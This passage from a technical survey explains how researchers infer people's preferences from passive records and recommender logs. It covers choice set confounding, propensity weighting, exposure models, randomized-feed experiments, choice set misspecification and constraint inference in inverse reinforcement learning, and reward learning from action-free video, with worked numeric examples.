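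Text archives, such as news reports of the strike, can add details that travel cards do not record. Larcom and colleagues cite a BBC article in which a commuter named Andy tried the river boat and expected to take it home as well. Another, Chris Fry, found the walk from Liverpool Street a refreshing change from the Circle Line and was thinking of switching permanently. Fry's comment gives three such details (the old option, the new one and a reason for preferring it), but it does not show whether Fry was still walking a month later.

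Other archives probably contain similar events, but finding them would take some work. To use one, a researcher needs records of comparable behavior before and after the change, and independent evidence of when and why the change happened.

| Event | Possible records | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A late delivery leaves a canteen without steak | Fixed camera at the counter | Separating a late delivery from a dish that sold out because it was popular |
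| A bridge closes for repairs | Traffic cameras, location traces | People who cancel their trips disappear from the records |
| A strike stops the trains | Diaries, social media posts, local news | People learn about new routes |
| A storm closes a shop | Cameras in other shops, letters | The storm also changes what people need |
| A new bus line opens | Street video, diaries | Planners may have chosen a street where demand was already growing |

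Fixed cameras are the most promising source of video, because they film the same place before and after the options change. If the canteen's steak fails to arrive on Tuesday, the footage shows how many more customers than usual take soup or pie, and a supplier's records could confirm that the steak wasn't delivered. Comparing that Tuesday with other Tuesdays would help rule out ordinary variation. Unrelated clips from a video site are much less useful, because different people may have uploaded the clips from before and after the change.

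Website logs record many changes in the options shown, but a change that an algorithm makes in response to a user's earlier clicks is not exogenous. An outage that removes the same videos for everyone would be a better natural experiment. A change of default needs separate treatment because it can alter what people do while leaving every option available.

Diaries and letters can show that a person noticed the change, which cameras and logs rarely do. The main weakness of diaries and letters is the small number of writers. Larcom and colleagues had data on thousands of commuters to detect a difference of at most 5 percentage points. In a collection of 100 diaries, the same difference would be about five people, and the researcher would have to distinguish them from diarists who changed their route for other reasons.

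## When the options shown depend on the person

A streaming service can record every film it offers a customer as well as the film the customer picks. Most passive records lack this list of options. But the service's recommender system chooses which films to offer by predicting what each customer will like. Customers who are offered different films therefore tend to have different tastes, and an analyst who compares their choices can mistake the difference in tastes for an effect of the films offered.

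*Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) calls this problem choice set confounding and illustrates it with people choosing a pet. A quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a cat three-quarters of the time and a dog otherwise. The rest are dog people, who do the reverse. Everyone can have a cat or a dog, and some people can also have a fish, which nobody wants. Cat people are offered the fish a quarter of the time, and dog people three-quarters of the time. In a population of 320, this gives the following choices.

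| Menu | Cat people | Dog people | Number choosing a dog | Share choosing a dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 60 | 60 | 15 + 45 = 60 | 1/2 |
| Cat, dog, fish | 20 | 180 | 5 + 135 = 140 | 7/10 |

Having a fish on the menu doesn't change anyone's choice. If all 320 people had the same menu, 200 of them, or 5/8, would choose a dog, with or without the fish. But an analyst who has the menus and choices and doesn't know who is a cat person might conclude that seeing a fish makes people want a dog.

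The error arises only when menus depend on the person and people's tastes differ. If the menus were random, or if everyone had the same tastes, the observed shares would match those of the whole population.

Checking a model's predictions against more data from the same platform would not expose the problem. Tomlinson and colleagues simulated 10,000 choices at a time and gradually made the menus depend more on people's tastes. As they did, three of their four models got better at predicting new choices from personalized menus but worse at predicting choices from random ones.

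Menus can depend on the person even without a recommender system. In a survey of San Francisco commuters, 72 percent of those who could drive alone, share a car or take public transit chose to drive alone. Among those who could also cycle, the figure was 83 percent, so adding cycling to the menu appeared to make driving alone more popular. But the researchers who prepared the data had inferred each commuter's options from personal details. For example, they counted driving as an option only for people with a license and a car in the household. When Tomlinson and colleagues took the commuters' characteristics into account, they no longer found a statistically significant effect of the menu on preferences. Anyone who reconstructs menus from what a video shows of a person's home could run into the same problem.

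### Weighting by the chance of seeing a menu

The remedy that Tomlinson and colleagues propose is to give more weight to choices from menus that a person was unlikely to see. Each choice gets the weight

1 / (N · P(C | x)),

where N is the number of different menus in the data and P(C | x) is the probability that someone with recorded characteristics x sees menu C.

Suppose the analyst learns who is a cat person, perhaps from earlier purchases. A cat person has a 3/4 chance of seeing the menu without the fish, so a cat person's choice from it gets a weight of 1/(2 × 3/4), or 2/3. A dog person has a 1/4 chance of seeing that menu, so a dog person's choice gets a weight of 2. The 60 cat people now count as 40 and the 60 dog people as 120, which restores the population's one-to-three ratio. The weighted number choosing a dog is 15 × 2/3 + 45 × 2, or 100 out of 160, which is the correct share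 of 5/8. The same calculation gives 5/8 for the menu with the fish.

The method assumes that everyone has some chance of seeing every menu, because weighting cannot make up for choices that nobody had the chance to make. It also assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the menu is unrelated to anything else about them. This second assumption is plausible if the analyst has all the information that the recommender used. It is much less plausible if shoppers create their own menus by browsing, since age and sex explain little of what a shopper clicks on.

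An analyst can instead include people's characteristics in the model of what they want. Those characteristics must then account for all the relevant differences in taste, which is usually harder than accounting for what an algorithm showed people.

Tomlinson and colleagues tried the weighting on hotel searches from Expedia, where the search results are the menu and the booking is the choice. There were too many possible lists of hotels to estimate a probability for each one, so they modeled the average price, star rating and other features of a list from details of the search, such as the number of adults and children.

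Before weighting, travelers seemed to dislike high prices strongly, but weighting greatly reduced this apparent dislike in all four models. The dislike probably looked strong because Expedia had already selected hotels that suited the traveler, who then took the cheapest. In a random list, many cheap hotels would be in the wrong place or of the wrong standard, so location and star rating would matter more.

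This explanation makes sense, but Tomlinson and colleagues had no bookings from random lists to test it against. The weights also depend on a rough model of how Expedia chose the lists. If Expedia used a traveler's past bookings to choose them, for example, the details of the current search would not be enough to correct for that.

A personalized menu can also be useful evidence of a user's tastes. If a service offers one user two romances and another user two dramas, it probably has evidence that their tastes differ. Tomlinson and colleagues grouped online shoppers by the products they had viewed and fitted a separate logit model to each group's purchases. These models described the purchases better than a standard model that inferred groups from the purchases alone.

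### How selection can imitate a decoy effect

Wang proved that people with stable rankings can produce any pattern of choices if the menus they see may depend on their tastes. To see why, imagine a separate group of people for each menu and each choice from it. Everyone in the group ranks that choice above everything else, and the platform shows them that menu. If each group's size matches how often that menu and choice occur together in the data, the groups reproduce the data exactly. A log of menus and choices therefore cannot show that people are inconsistent unless the researcher knows something about how the platform assigned the menus.

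In Wang's example, a food delivery app lists a sushi restaurant called Aki and a pizzeria called Bella Napoli. Half the users prefer Aki and half prefer Bella Napoli. A third restaurant, Chiyo, sells expensive sushi that nobody orders. The app shows Chiyo to 90 percent of the sushi lovers and 10 percent of the pizza lovers, so half of all users see it. The table gives orders as percentages of all users.

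| Restaurants shown | Order from Aki | Order from Bella Napoli | Order from Chiyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aki, Bella Napoli | 5% | 45% | |
| Aki, Bella Napoli, Chiyo | 45% | 5% | 0% |

Aki's share of orders is 0.1 among users who don't see Chiyo and 0.9 among those who do. This looks like a decoy effect, in which an unattractive option makes a similar but better one more appealing.

The table also contains enough information to correct the mistake. Every user could order from both Aki and Bella Napoli, and nobody chose Chiyo, so every order shows which of the first two the user prefers. Aki received 5 + 45 = 50 percent of the orders, so its share would also be 50 percent if everyone saw only those two restaurants.

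If everyone saw all three, Aki's share would be between 45 and 50 percent. The 45 percent of users who chose Aki from the full list would choose it again, and the 50 percent who chose Bella Napoli would still prefer it to Aki. The remaining 5 percent ordered from Aki without seeing Chiyo, which they might have liked better.

The same reasoning limits the possible share for any option on any menu. The lowest possible share is the percentage of all users who chose the option from that menu or from a larger one containing all the same options. The highest is 100 percent minus the percentage of all users who could have chosen the option but chose another of that menu's options instead.

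These calculations require knowing how often each menu was shown, which researchers often discard after computing the share of users who chose each option from that menu. Suppose the app showed Chiyo to only 2 percent of users, and Aki's shares were still 0.1 without Chiyo and 0.9 with it. Only 11.6 percent of users would then prefer Aki to Bella Napoli (9.8 percent who did not see Chiyo plus 1.8 percent who did). Aki's high share among users who saw Chiyo would come from a small and unusual group.

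Wang's limits rule out a decoy effect by assuming that each person has a stable ranking, since adding an option never makes someone with a stable ranking switch to another option that was already there. The data fit a real decoy effect just as well. The app could show Chiyo to a random selection of users to find out which explanation is right.

Wang also shows that data from several cities can give exact shares instead of ranges. The app must use the same rule everywhere, and a user's chance of seeing a menu must depend only on what that user would choose from it. Suppose that in a second city, 6 percent of users see the short list and choose Aki, and 36 percent see it and choose Bella Napoli. Let a and b be the chances that people who prefer Aki and Bella Napoli, respectively, see the short list. Dividing each percentage by the matching chance gives the share of the city with that preference,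 and the two shares must add up to one:

- First city: 0.05/a + 0.45/b = 1
- Second city: 0.06/a + 0.36/b = 1

The solution is a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, so 60 percent of the second city prefers Aki. The method needs at least as many cities as options on the menu, and tastes must differ enough between cities. It fails if the app uses different rules in different cities.

### Clicks without a record of what people saw

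Many logs record what people clicked but not which options they were shown. A listener who has never played a song may dislike it or may never have come across it. *Towards Reliable Negative Sampling for Recommendation with Implicit Feedback via In-Community Popularity* (2026) describes missing interactions as ambiguous for this reason. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026) makes the same point about university libraries, where an ebook may go unopened because nobody has found it.

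A record of what was recommended to a person doesn't necessarily show which options they had. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) studied six months of logs from a news app, covering 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. Where a comparison was possible, only 11.3 percent of clicks were on articles in the user's recommendation list for that day, slightly above the 9.1 percent expected from a comparable pool of articles. Users also reached articles through headlines, category tabs, searches and notifications, so an analyst who treated the list as the full set of options would leave out the article chosen in most of these clicks. Nor was there evidence that the recommended articles had appeared on the user's screen or had been recommended before the click.

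One response is to estimate what people saw. Liang, McInerney and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, developed an early model that separates exposure to an item from liking it. In a simplified version, let μ be the chance that a listener has come across a song and p the chance of playing it after coming across it. If the listener has not played the song, Bayes' rule gives

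P(came across it | no play) = μ(1 − p) / [μ(1 − p) + 1 − μ].

A Radiohead fan might have a 50 percent chance of having come across each of two songs. Having come across them, the fan would play the one by Radiohead with probability 0.9 and the other, in a style the fan rarely listens to, with probability 0.1. If the fan has played neither, the chance of having come across the Radiohead song falls to 9 percent, but the chance for the other song falls only to 47 percent. The missing play therefore counts much less against the Radiohead song. The algorithm uses these probabilities as weights to re-estimate the fan's tastes, then recalculates the probabilities, and repeats both steps until its predictions stop improving.

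The model's weakness is that it uses its estimate of the fan's tastes to discount evidence against that estimate. If the fan has grown tired of Radiohead, the model may still infer that the fan hasn't discovered the songs. Play counts alone can't distinguish the two, just as the dinner footage could not separate people's tastes from what was in their kitchens. Liang and colleagues found that performance was highly sensitive to how they set the initial chance of exposure.

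They compared their model with a standard one that gives every missing click the same low weight. On a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect, their model scored higher for music (0.263 versus 0.255) but lower for visits to restaurants and other venues (0.116 versus 0.118). Their model improved when they added separate information about exposure, such as location. For example, it can then give less weight to a New Yorker's failure to visit a restaurant in Las Vegas, which is weak evidence of dislike.

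These tests measured how well the model predicted clicks that the researchers had held back, not exposure. The model inferred that one listener who liked indie rock had probably not come across "Dog Days Are Over" by Florence and the Machine. It was right about the listener's taste, but the listener had played the song, and the play was missing only because the researchers had held it back.

Platforms that record the probability of showing each item can use weights instead. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the standard method, which divides each click by the probability that the user saw the item. Suppose a service shows a cooking video to half of its 1,000 keen cooks and to 1 percent of its 9,000 other users. Of the 500 cooks who see it, 300 click, and so do 9 of the 90 others who see it. The raw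 click rate is 52 percent. The weighted estimate is 300/0.5 + 9/0.01 = 1,500 clicks if all 10,000 users saw the video, or 15 percent.

The estimate is correct on average but can vary a lot, because each click from someone who isn't a keen cook counts as 100. Three more such clicks would raise the estimate from 15 to 18 percent. If the service never showed the video to people who aren't keen cooks, weighting could not show how they would respond.

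Weighting correctly for how often people see an item doesn't account for the effect of the items shown beside it. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) distinguishes overexposure, where some items appear more often than others, from competition, where some items tend to appear beside more popular rivals. A mediocre video will get more clicks when the videos beside it are less appealing. Models based on the whole menu of options can reduce both biases, but the existing proof that they remove them assumes that the researcher has the right model of how people choose.

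### Randomly chosen songs and videos

A platform can avoid much of this guesswork by occasionally showing people items at random. In 2006, Yahoo's online radio service asked users to rate ten songs chosen at random from a set of 1,000. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) compared these ratings with those that 5,400 of the users had previously chosen to give. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs.

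When users had rated the same song both times, the two ratings generally agreed, which suggests that being asked to rate songs for a study didn't make people harsher. The difference seems to come from which songs people hear and choose to rate. About 65 percent of users said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Asked how often they rated songs they loved, 94 percent chose "very often" from five possible answers, compared with 37 percent for songs they felt neutral about.

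The video app Kuaishou later ran a much larger experiment without telling its users. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how the app sometimes replaced one video in a user's recommended list with a random one from a pool of 7,583. Over 17 days in 2022, it did this about 1.2 million times for 27,285 users.

In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used these data to compare responses to recommended and random videos, keeping the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos in both groups. On average, people watched 33.6 percent of a video when the app had recommended it and 13.3 percent when it had appeared at random. Most of the gap remained when the researchers compared recommended and random showings of the same video, as one would expect if the recommender was good at finding the right audience. The rest arose because the recommender showed some videos more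 often than others.

The ranking of video categories differed less between the two groups, with a correlation of 0.78 and seven of the ten most-watched categories in common. An analyst with only the ordinary logs would therefore greatly overestimate how much of a typical video people watch, but get the order of the categories roughly right.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a simple correction. They subtracted each user's average from that user's viewing figures, then set the overall average to match that of random videos. This reduced the average error by 80 percent, but the error in the differences between categories fell by only 21 percent, and the ranking did not reliably improve. A separate correction for each category worked better. When they estimated it from nine days of random videos and applied it to the following eight days, the average error was 2.5 percentage points, compared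 with 5.3 for a single overall correction. Both corrections need some random data, which most archived logs don't have.

Only the inserted videos were random. The rest of the list was still personalized, so a user who skipped a random video could move on to one the app had picked for them. The 13.3 percent figure partly reflects the appeal of that alternative, and people might watch more of the same videos in an entirely random feed. Watch time may also be a poor measure of what people value.

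Experiments that vary fewer things are easier to interpret. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) uses tests from the website Upworthy, which randomly assigned different headlines to the same article and image. Researchers can therefore attribute a difference in clicks between two headlines to the wording, but that difference doesn't measure how much readers wanted the article compared with any other.

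## What reward-learning algorithms assume a person could have done

Platform logs sometimes record which options a person had, but a film of someone cooking does not. A researcher who applies inverse reinforcement learning to the film must therefore supply the options by listing the possible actions and modeling their effects. If the model includes taking steak from the fridge as an action that always succeeds, everyone who eats soup counts as having turned down steak, even those who had none.

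Many algorithms use the logit formula that Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi routes, which divides by a sum over every possible course of action. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes how such an algorithm learns. The algorithm compares the features of the observed behavior with the average features of all possible courses of action, weighted by their probability under the current reward estimate. If the observed behavior has more of a feature than that average, the algorithm raises the feature's weight.

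Suppose an office worker climbs two flights of stairs every morning. If the model includes an elevator, the average course of action has fewer stairs than the worker's, so the algorithm raises the weight on stairs as if the worker enjoyed the climb. If the elevator was out of order and the researcher leaves it out of the model, every possible course of action includes the same two flights, and the weight doesn't change.

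### The reward-rational choice formula

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers many kinds of behavior from which a robot might learn what a person wants. In its simpler form, a person with reward function r picks option c from choice set C with probability

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

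The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the choice is random, and as β grows, the formula approaches ordinary revealed preference inference. The function ψ translates a choice into a course of action for the robot. This is needed because a reward function can score a robot's movements but not a spoken instruction or a push on its arm.

The choice set C depends on the kind of behavior. When a researcher shows someone two robot movements and asks which is better, C contains those two. When someone demonstrates a task, C usually contains every movement they could have demonstrated, and nobody lists them. Jeon and colleagues point out that an unlisted set is useful because the person searches through it without the researcher's help, but risky because the researcher may assume the wrong set. Passive records have the same problem, and unlike demonstrators,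 the people in them were not trying to teach anyone.

An example shows how much the assumed set of options matters. A shopper buys a medium pack of peanuts. Someone who wants more peanuts values a small, medium and large pack at 0, 1 and 2, and someone who wants fewer peanuts values them at 2, 1 and 0. Before the purchase, the researcher thinks the shopper is equally likely to want more or fewer. With β set to 1, Bayes' rule gives the following results.

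| Assumed options | Chance of buying medium if the shopper wants more | Chance of buying medium if the shopper wants fewer | Resulting chance that the shopper wants more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, medium | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Small, medium, large | 24% | 24% | 50% |
| Medium, large | 27% | 73% | 27% |

The purchase is the same in every row. If the shop had run out of large packs and the researcher wrongly thought it had run out of small ones, the researcher would infer the opposite of the correct preference.

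### Five ways to get the choice set wrong

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), the main study of this error, describes a shop with two packs of peanuts, a cheap one in dull packaging and an expensive one with fewer peanuts in flashy packaging. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

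They divided such errors into five classes, according to whether the assumed set is smaller than the real one, larger or partly different, and whether the best option across both sets was really available to the person. A sixth combination is impossible, because the person really had every option in a smaller assumed set. The packs in the table illustrate each class for a shopper who wants as many peanuts as possible. The last two columns give the results of the experiment.

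| Class | Real options | Assumed options | Usual effect on confidence | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: too few | Small, medium, large | Small, large | Too confident | 0.04 |
| A2: too many | Small, large | Small, medium, large | Not confident enough | −0.04 |
| A3: partly different | Medium, large | Small, large | Too confident | −0.001 |
| B2: too many, including a better one | Small, medium | Small, medium, large | Not confident enough | 0.228 |
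| B3: partly different, including a better one | Small, medium | Medium, large | Varied | 2.059 |

The experiment used four simulated worlds, each a grid of 20 by 20 squares with lava in some places and a goal in one corner. A simulated person picked the best route from a limited set. The algorithm knew how much the person valued the goal and had to infer the value of touching lava and of each extra step. Freedman and colleagues drew 24 random pairs of real and assumed sets for each class, six in each world, using routes that were best under at least one possible reward function.

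They measured confidence by entropy, which is zero when the algorithm assigns all probability to one reward function and rises as the probability spreads over more of them. The entropy change is the entropy with the real choice set minus the entropy with the assumed one, so a positive number means overconfidence. This measure can miss a serious error. In the peanut example, mistaking a choice between small and medium for one between medium and large changes the answer from 73 to 27 percent, but the entropy change is zero because the algorithm reaches the opposite conclusion with equal confidence.

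Regret is the true reward the algorithm loses by learning with the assumed choice set instead of the real one. Suppose the algorithm then buys peanuts for the shopper from a full shelf. After learning with the real options, it would buy a large pack, worth 2, but after learning with the wrong ones, it would buy a small pack, worth 0, so the regret is 2. Regret can be negative, because a wrong set sometimes leads to a better guess by luck.

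Luck of this kind explains why the first two classes cancel out. If assuming a smaller set does some harm, then swapping the real and assumed sets produces a case where assuming a larger set does equal good. Freedman and colleagues prove that average regret is zero whenever the person would make the same choice from both sets and either set is equally likely to be the real one. A researcher who always errs in the same direction cannot rely on this. Even in the experiment, regret within each of these classes had a standard deviation of 0.49.

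The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong set often made no difference to what the algorithm did. The high average for B3 comes from a few extreme cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In one example of this class, the person had only two routes available, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route in the assumed set was shorter and had less lava, so the algorithm inferred that the person wanted a long walk through lava. Only B3 allows this complete reversal of the person's preferences, because the person's choice can be the worst option in the assumed set.

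Random sets are not very realistic, so the researchers also tried a plausible human bias in a fifth world. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think they should finish at a goal. The algorithm's set included one more route, which avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The person took a long route through some lava to the goal, and the algorithm treated this as a rejection of the safe route. This one extra route led to an entropy change of −0.614, meaning the algorithm was less confident than it should have been, and a regret of 0.666.

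### Whether to assume too many options or too few

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, since this makes class A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend assuming a small one. In their example, someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee cannot keep the cup level and spills some. An algorithm that assumes the user could have made any movement will infer that the user wanted to spill coffee.

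The proof assumes that people always choose their best option, that no two options tie, and that the assumed set of options includes whatever the person did. The peanut example illustrates the proof if we add a third kind of shopper, who likes a medium pack best. The shop has small and medium packs, and a shopper buys medium.

| Assumed options | What the shopper may want |
|---|---|
| Medium | More, a medium amount or fewer |
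| Small, medium (correct) | More or a medium amount |
| Small, medium, large | A medium amount |

A researcher who assumes too few options leaves extra explanations open and, at worst, learns nothing, while assuming too many can rule out the true explanation. If this shopper would have bought a large pack had one been available, the assumption in the last row leads to complete confidence in the wrong answer.

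The advice fails when people make mistakes. Suppose a shopper who wants more peanuts picks up a medium pack by accident from a full shelf. With β equal to 1, a researcher who assumes all three options were available still puts the chance that the shopper wants more at 50 percent, as in the earlier table. If the researcher assumes only medium and large were available, the estimate falls to 27 percent, so the smaller set leads to a false conclusion. The proof also does not cover sets that both omit available options and include unavailable ones, like those in class B3.

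The two papers also reach different conclusions about confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that smaller assumed sets of options make an algorithm more cautious, but in the grid worlds smaller sets tended to make it overconfident. This is probably because the grid-world algorithm allowed for mistakes in the person's choices. An extra option that is nearly as good as the chosen one then lowers the chosen option's probability, which can make the true reward function look less likely. If the algorithm assumes the person chooses perfectly, an option that is only nearly as good has no effect.

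The experiment also gives some support to assuming small sets. Average regret was higher when the assumed set included a better option that the person lacked (0.228 in B2) than when it was only too small (0.04 in A1). With passive records, including an attractive option that the person never had, such as the starving person's missing dinner, is probably a more serious error than omitting one they did have. That is a reason to leave out doubtful options, or at least to repeat the estimate without them.

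Watching people's choices is a slow way to learn their options, because people rarely choose bad ones. Even a long record may not include every act that was possible. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a fairly reliable user (β = 5) can either tilt the cup or turn it over, the chance of seeing it turned over at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 percent.

One algorithm generates alternatives by altering what the person did. It compares each movement with versions that are noisier, use fewer joystick commands or change direction less often. In a test with ten students and three tasks, it estimated the intended goal more accurately than a method that assumed users could make any movement. The participants also preferred its results.

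Similar alternatives might work for video, since someone who carefully chops vegetables could nearly always have chopped them less carefully. The comparison would be evidence that the cook cares about even pieces, but it wouldn't show whether they would have preferred steak.

### Forbidden or disliked

When a person never takes a path that looks attractive, a researcher can instead infer that the path was unavailable. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a known reward function and look for the options that were missing. A constraint removes courses of action from the sum in the likelihood's denominator, which makes the remaining ones more likely. The best constraint therefore removes as much probability as possible without removing anything that people did.

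In the logit example, the commuters' exponentiated utilities are 6 for driving, 3 for the bus and 1 for walking. If a commuter with these tastes never drives in ten trips, removing driving from the assumed options lowers the denominator from 10 to 4 and makes the record (10/4)¹⁰, or about 9,500, times as likely. That commuter almost certainly has no car. If another commuter never walks in ten trips, removing walking makes the record only (10/9)¹⁰, or about 2.9, times as likely, so that commuter may have been able to walk but not felt like it.

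Removing any unused option makes the recorded behavior more likely, so an unrestricted search would conclude that people could not have done anything they did not do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time and stopping when the gain in likelihood becomes small. They tested the method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. The algorithm first learned a reward function from walks across the empty floor, then used the new walks to detect the obstacle. It missed some of the blocked squares and wrongly marked three others as blocked. In a simulated grid, it also failed to detect a ban on moving diagonally backward, because such moves would have been rare even without the ban.

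Methods that infer constraints from behavior generally assume that the researcher knows the reward, because many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behavior (*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). For example, a commuter who hates driving produces the same record as one with no car. Recent work often keeps this assumption. The method in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) still relies on observable rewards. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) infers constraints from examples of safe behavior, assuming that the behavior earns as much reward as the constraints allow.

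Researchers who use passive records usually want to learn the reward. Some data can still distinguish a prohibition from a dislike, because a strong enough reason can outweigh a dislike. If people cross a lawn only when they are late, they probably dislike crossing it. If nobody crosses it, however late they are and wherever they are going, a fence or a rule is a more likely explanation.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, infer shared constraints by combining records of people with different goals. The constraint inferred from a single task tends to forbid everything the person did not do, and additional tasks narrow it. Their condition for identifying the constraint exactly requires as many distinct patterns of behavior as there are pairs of states and actions, each limited by the constraint and none a mixture of the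 others. A grid of 9 by 9 squares with eight possible moves would require 648 patterns.

The algorithm in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does not require people's goals as input. It treats any mixture of the observed safe behaviors as safe and avoids everything else. Lindner, Chen and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, no larger set is certain to be safe. This rule is sensible for a robot, but it leaves open whether people avoided other behaviors because they had to or because they had no use for them.

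They also prove that a penalty in the reward function cannot always replace a constraint. If a canteen allows two steaks a week, a diner who values each steak at 5 and another who values each at 10 may both eat exactly two. A penalty of 5 per steak could explain why the first diner stops at two, but the second would still gain from eating more. A penalty of 10 would make the first diner eat none. When people with such different appetites stop at the same amount, a limit explains their behavior better than a shared dislike does.

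The difference also matters for predictions. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares learning a separate constraint with adding a correction to a known reward function. The correction needs less data, by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² in the paper's upper bounds, where γ is the weight on a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. When γ is 0.9, that factor is 100. But a correction that keeps people off the lawn may fail when something more valuable is on the other side, whereas a constraint still rules out crossing.

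Constraints do not always carry over to new situations either. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that these methods learn to avoid both the failure and every situation that would make it unavoidable. For example, a cautious driver never approaches a wall too fast to stop. The maximum safe speed depends on the brakes, so a constraint learned from one car may be wrong for another.

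The label "constraint" can be misleading when applied to human values. Scobee and Sastry use it for both a speed limit and the limits of a car's engine, but a driver can choose to break only the speed limit. A vegetarian who never eats meat behaves just like someone under a hard constraint. An algorithm that removed meat from the vegetarian's choice set would correctly predict that the next meal has no meat, but it would mistake one of the person's firmest values for a lack of options.

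### How small errors in the model affect the inferred reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that the usual models of behavior do not guarantee a nearly correct reward function, even when the models themselves are nearly correct. They consider any rule for predicting behavior from a reward function. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all ways of behaving in the same order.

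Skalse and Abate's most general result concerns small errors in the behavior itself. They prove that for any model in which behavior changes smoothly with the reward, reward functions at almost the maximum distance from each other can produce arbitrarily similar behavior. Under the logit formula, for example, a person who values soup 0.01 more than steak chooses soup 50.25 percent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75 percent of the time.

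Another result concerns how much people care about the future. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even with the right model, behavior never completely determines a reward function, because some changes to the reward don't affect what people do. Suppose a person gains 9 on entering a room and loses 10 on leaving it the next day. If they value tomorrow's rewards at 0.9 of today's, the gain and loss cancel, so an algorithm that uses 0.9 cannot determine whether they are part of the reward. But if the correct figure is 0.8, the loss is worth only 8 today, and a person with this reward function would go out of their way to visit the room. Since the gain and loss could be any size, even a tiny error in this figure can matter.

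The result closest to the problem of unknown options concerns the effects of actions. Suppose a commuter takes the bus as often as they walk, and the researcher believes that the bus is on time 90 percent of the time. If walking is worth 0, the bus must also be worth 0 on average. An on-time bus could be worth 1 and a late one −9, or an on-time bus −1 and a late one 9, and the algorithm cannot distinguish between these two sets of values. If the bus is really on time 89 percent of the time, it is worth −0.1 on average under the first set and 0.1 under the second, so the commuter should walk under the first and take the bus under the second. If the values were a hundred times larger, these averages would be too.

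Skalse and Abate prove that for nearly any sensible model, any error in the discount or in the effects of actions, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, a value they describe as very large. A model that includes an option the person did not have is wrong about the effects of actions. For example, a model that assumes pushing a locked door opens it is wrong about what pushing does, usually by much more than one percentage point.

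These results describe the worst case, so they do not show that typical errors are this large. Some errors are harmless, such as using the wrong β in the logit formula, which does not change the inferred order of preferences. Skalse and Abate suggest that researchers might avoid some problems by considering fewer reward functions, as long as the true one remains among them. In the bus example, a researcher could reasonably assume that nobody prefers a late bus and so rule out the second set of values.

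## What rewards learned from action-free video measure

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a list of actions and their effects, which most video lacks. Roboticists call such video action-free because it shows a sequence of situations without recording the actions that led from one to the next. They still want to learn from it because videos of people doing chores are plentiful and a robot practicing a chore needs feedback at every step. Several of their methods turn video into a reward function without anyone listing what the people in it could have done.

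### Four ways to score behavior from video

The simplest score is progress toward the end of a clip. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, train a model on pairs of frames from videos of an expert completing a task. If a clip has T frames, the model learns to estimate the distance from frame u to frame v as

d = (v − u) / (T − 1).

In a 101-frame clip of someone washing dishes, the distance from frame 21 to frame 46 is 0.25, and the distance from frame 46 to frame 21 is −0.25. When a robot later attempts the task, its reward at each step is the estimated distance from its previous camera frame to its current one, plus a bonus for success. A high reward means the scene is changing as it does when an expert gets closer to finishing. On nine of ten simulated tasks, each with 100 expert videos, this reward led to faster learning and more success than any rival method. The estimate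 can be wrong when a task involves going back and forth. If a hand is in the same place four steps before the end and again one step before the end, a model that sees single frames will estimate 2.5 steps remaining both times.

An earlier approach starts with a model that generates video. A method called VIPER trained such a model on expert clips and rewarded a robot with the log probability of each new camera frame. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, instead rewarded the robot when the model was confident about what would come next:

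reward = E[log p(next frame | recent frames)],

where E is an average over the model's own predictions. This is the negative of the entropy, so a high score means that the recent frames resemble expert video closely enough for the model to expect a narrow range of continuations. Suppose that after soaping a plate, experts rinse it 90 percent of the time and stack it 10 percent of the time. VIPER's reward would be −0.11 for rinsing and −2.30 for stacking. Diffusion Reward would give −0.33 at that moment whichever came next, and −0.69 if experts were evenly split.

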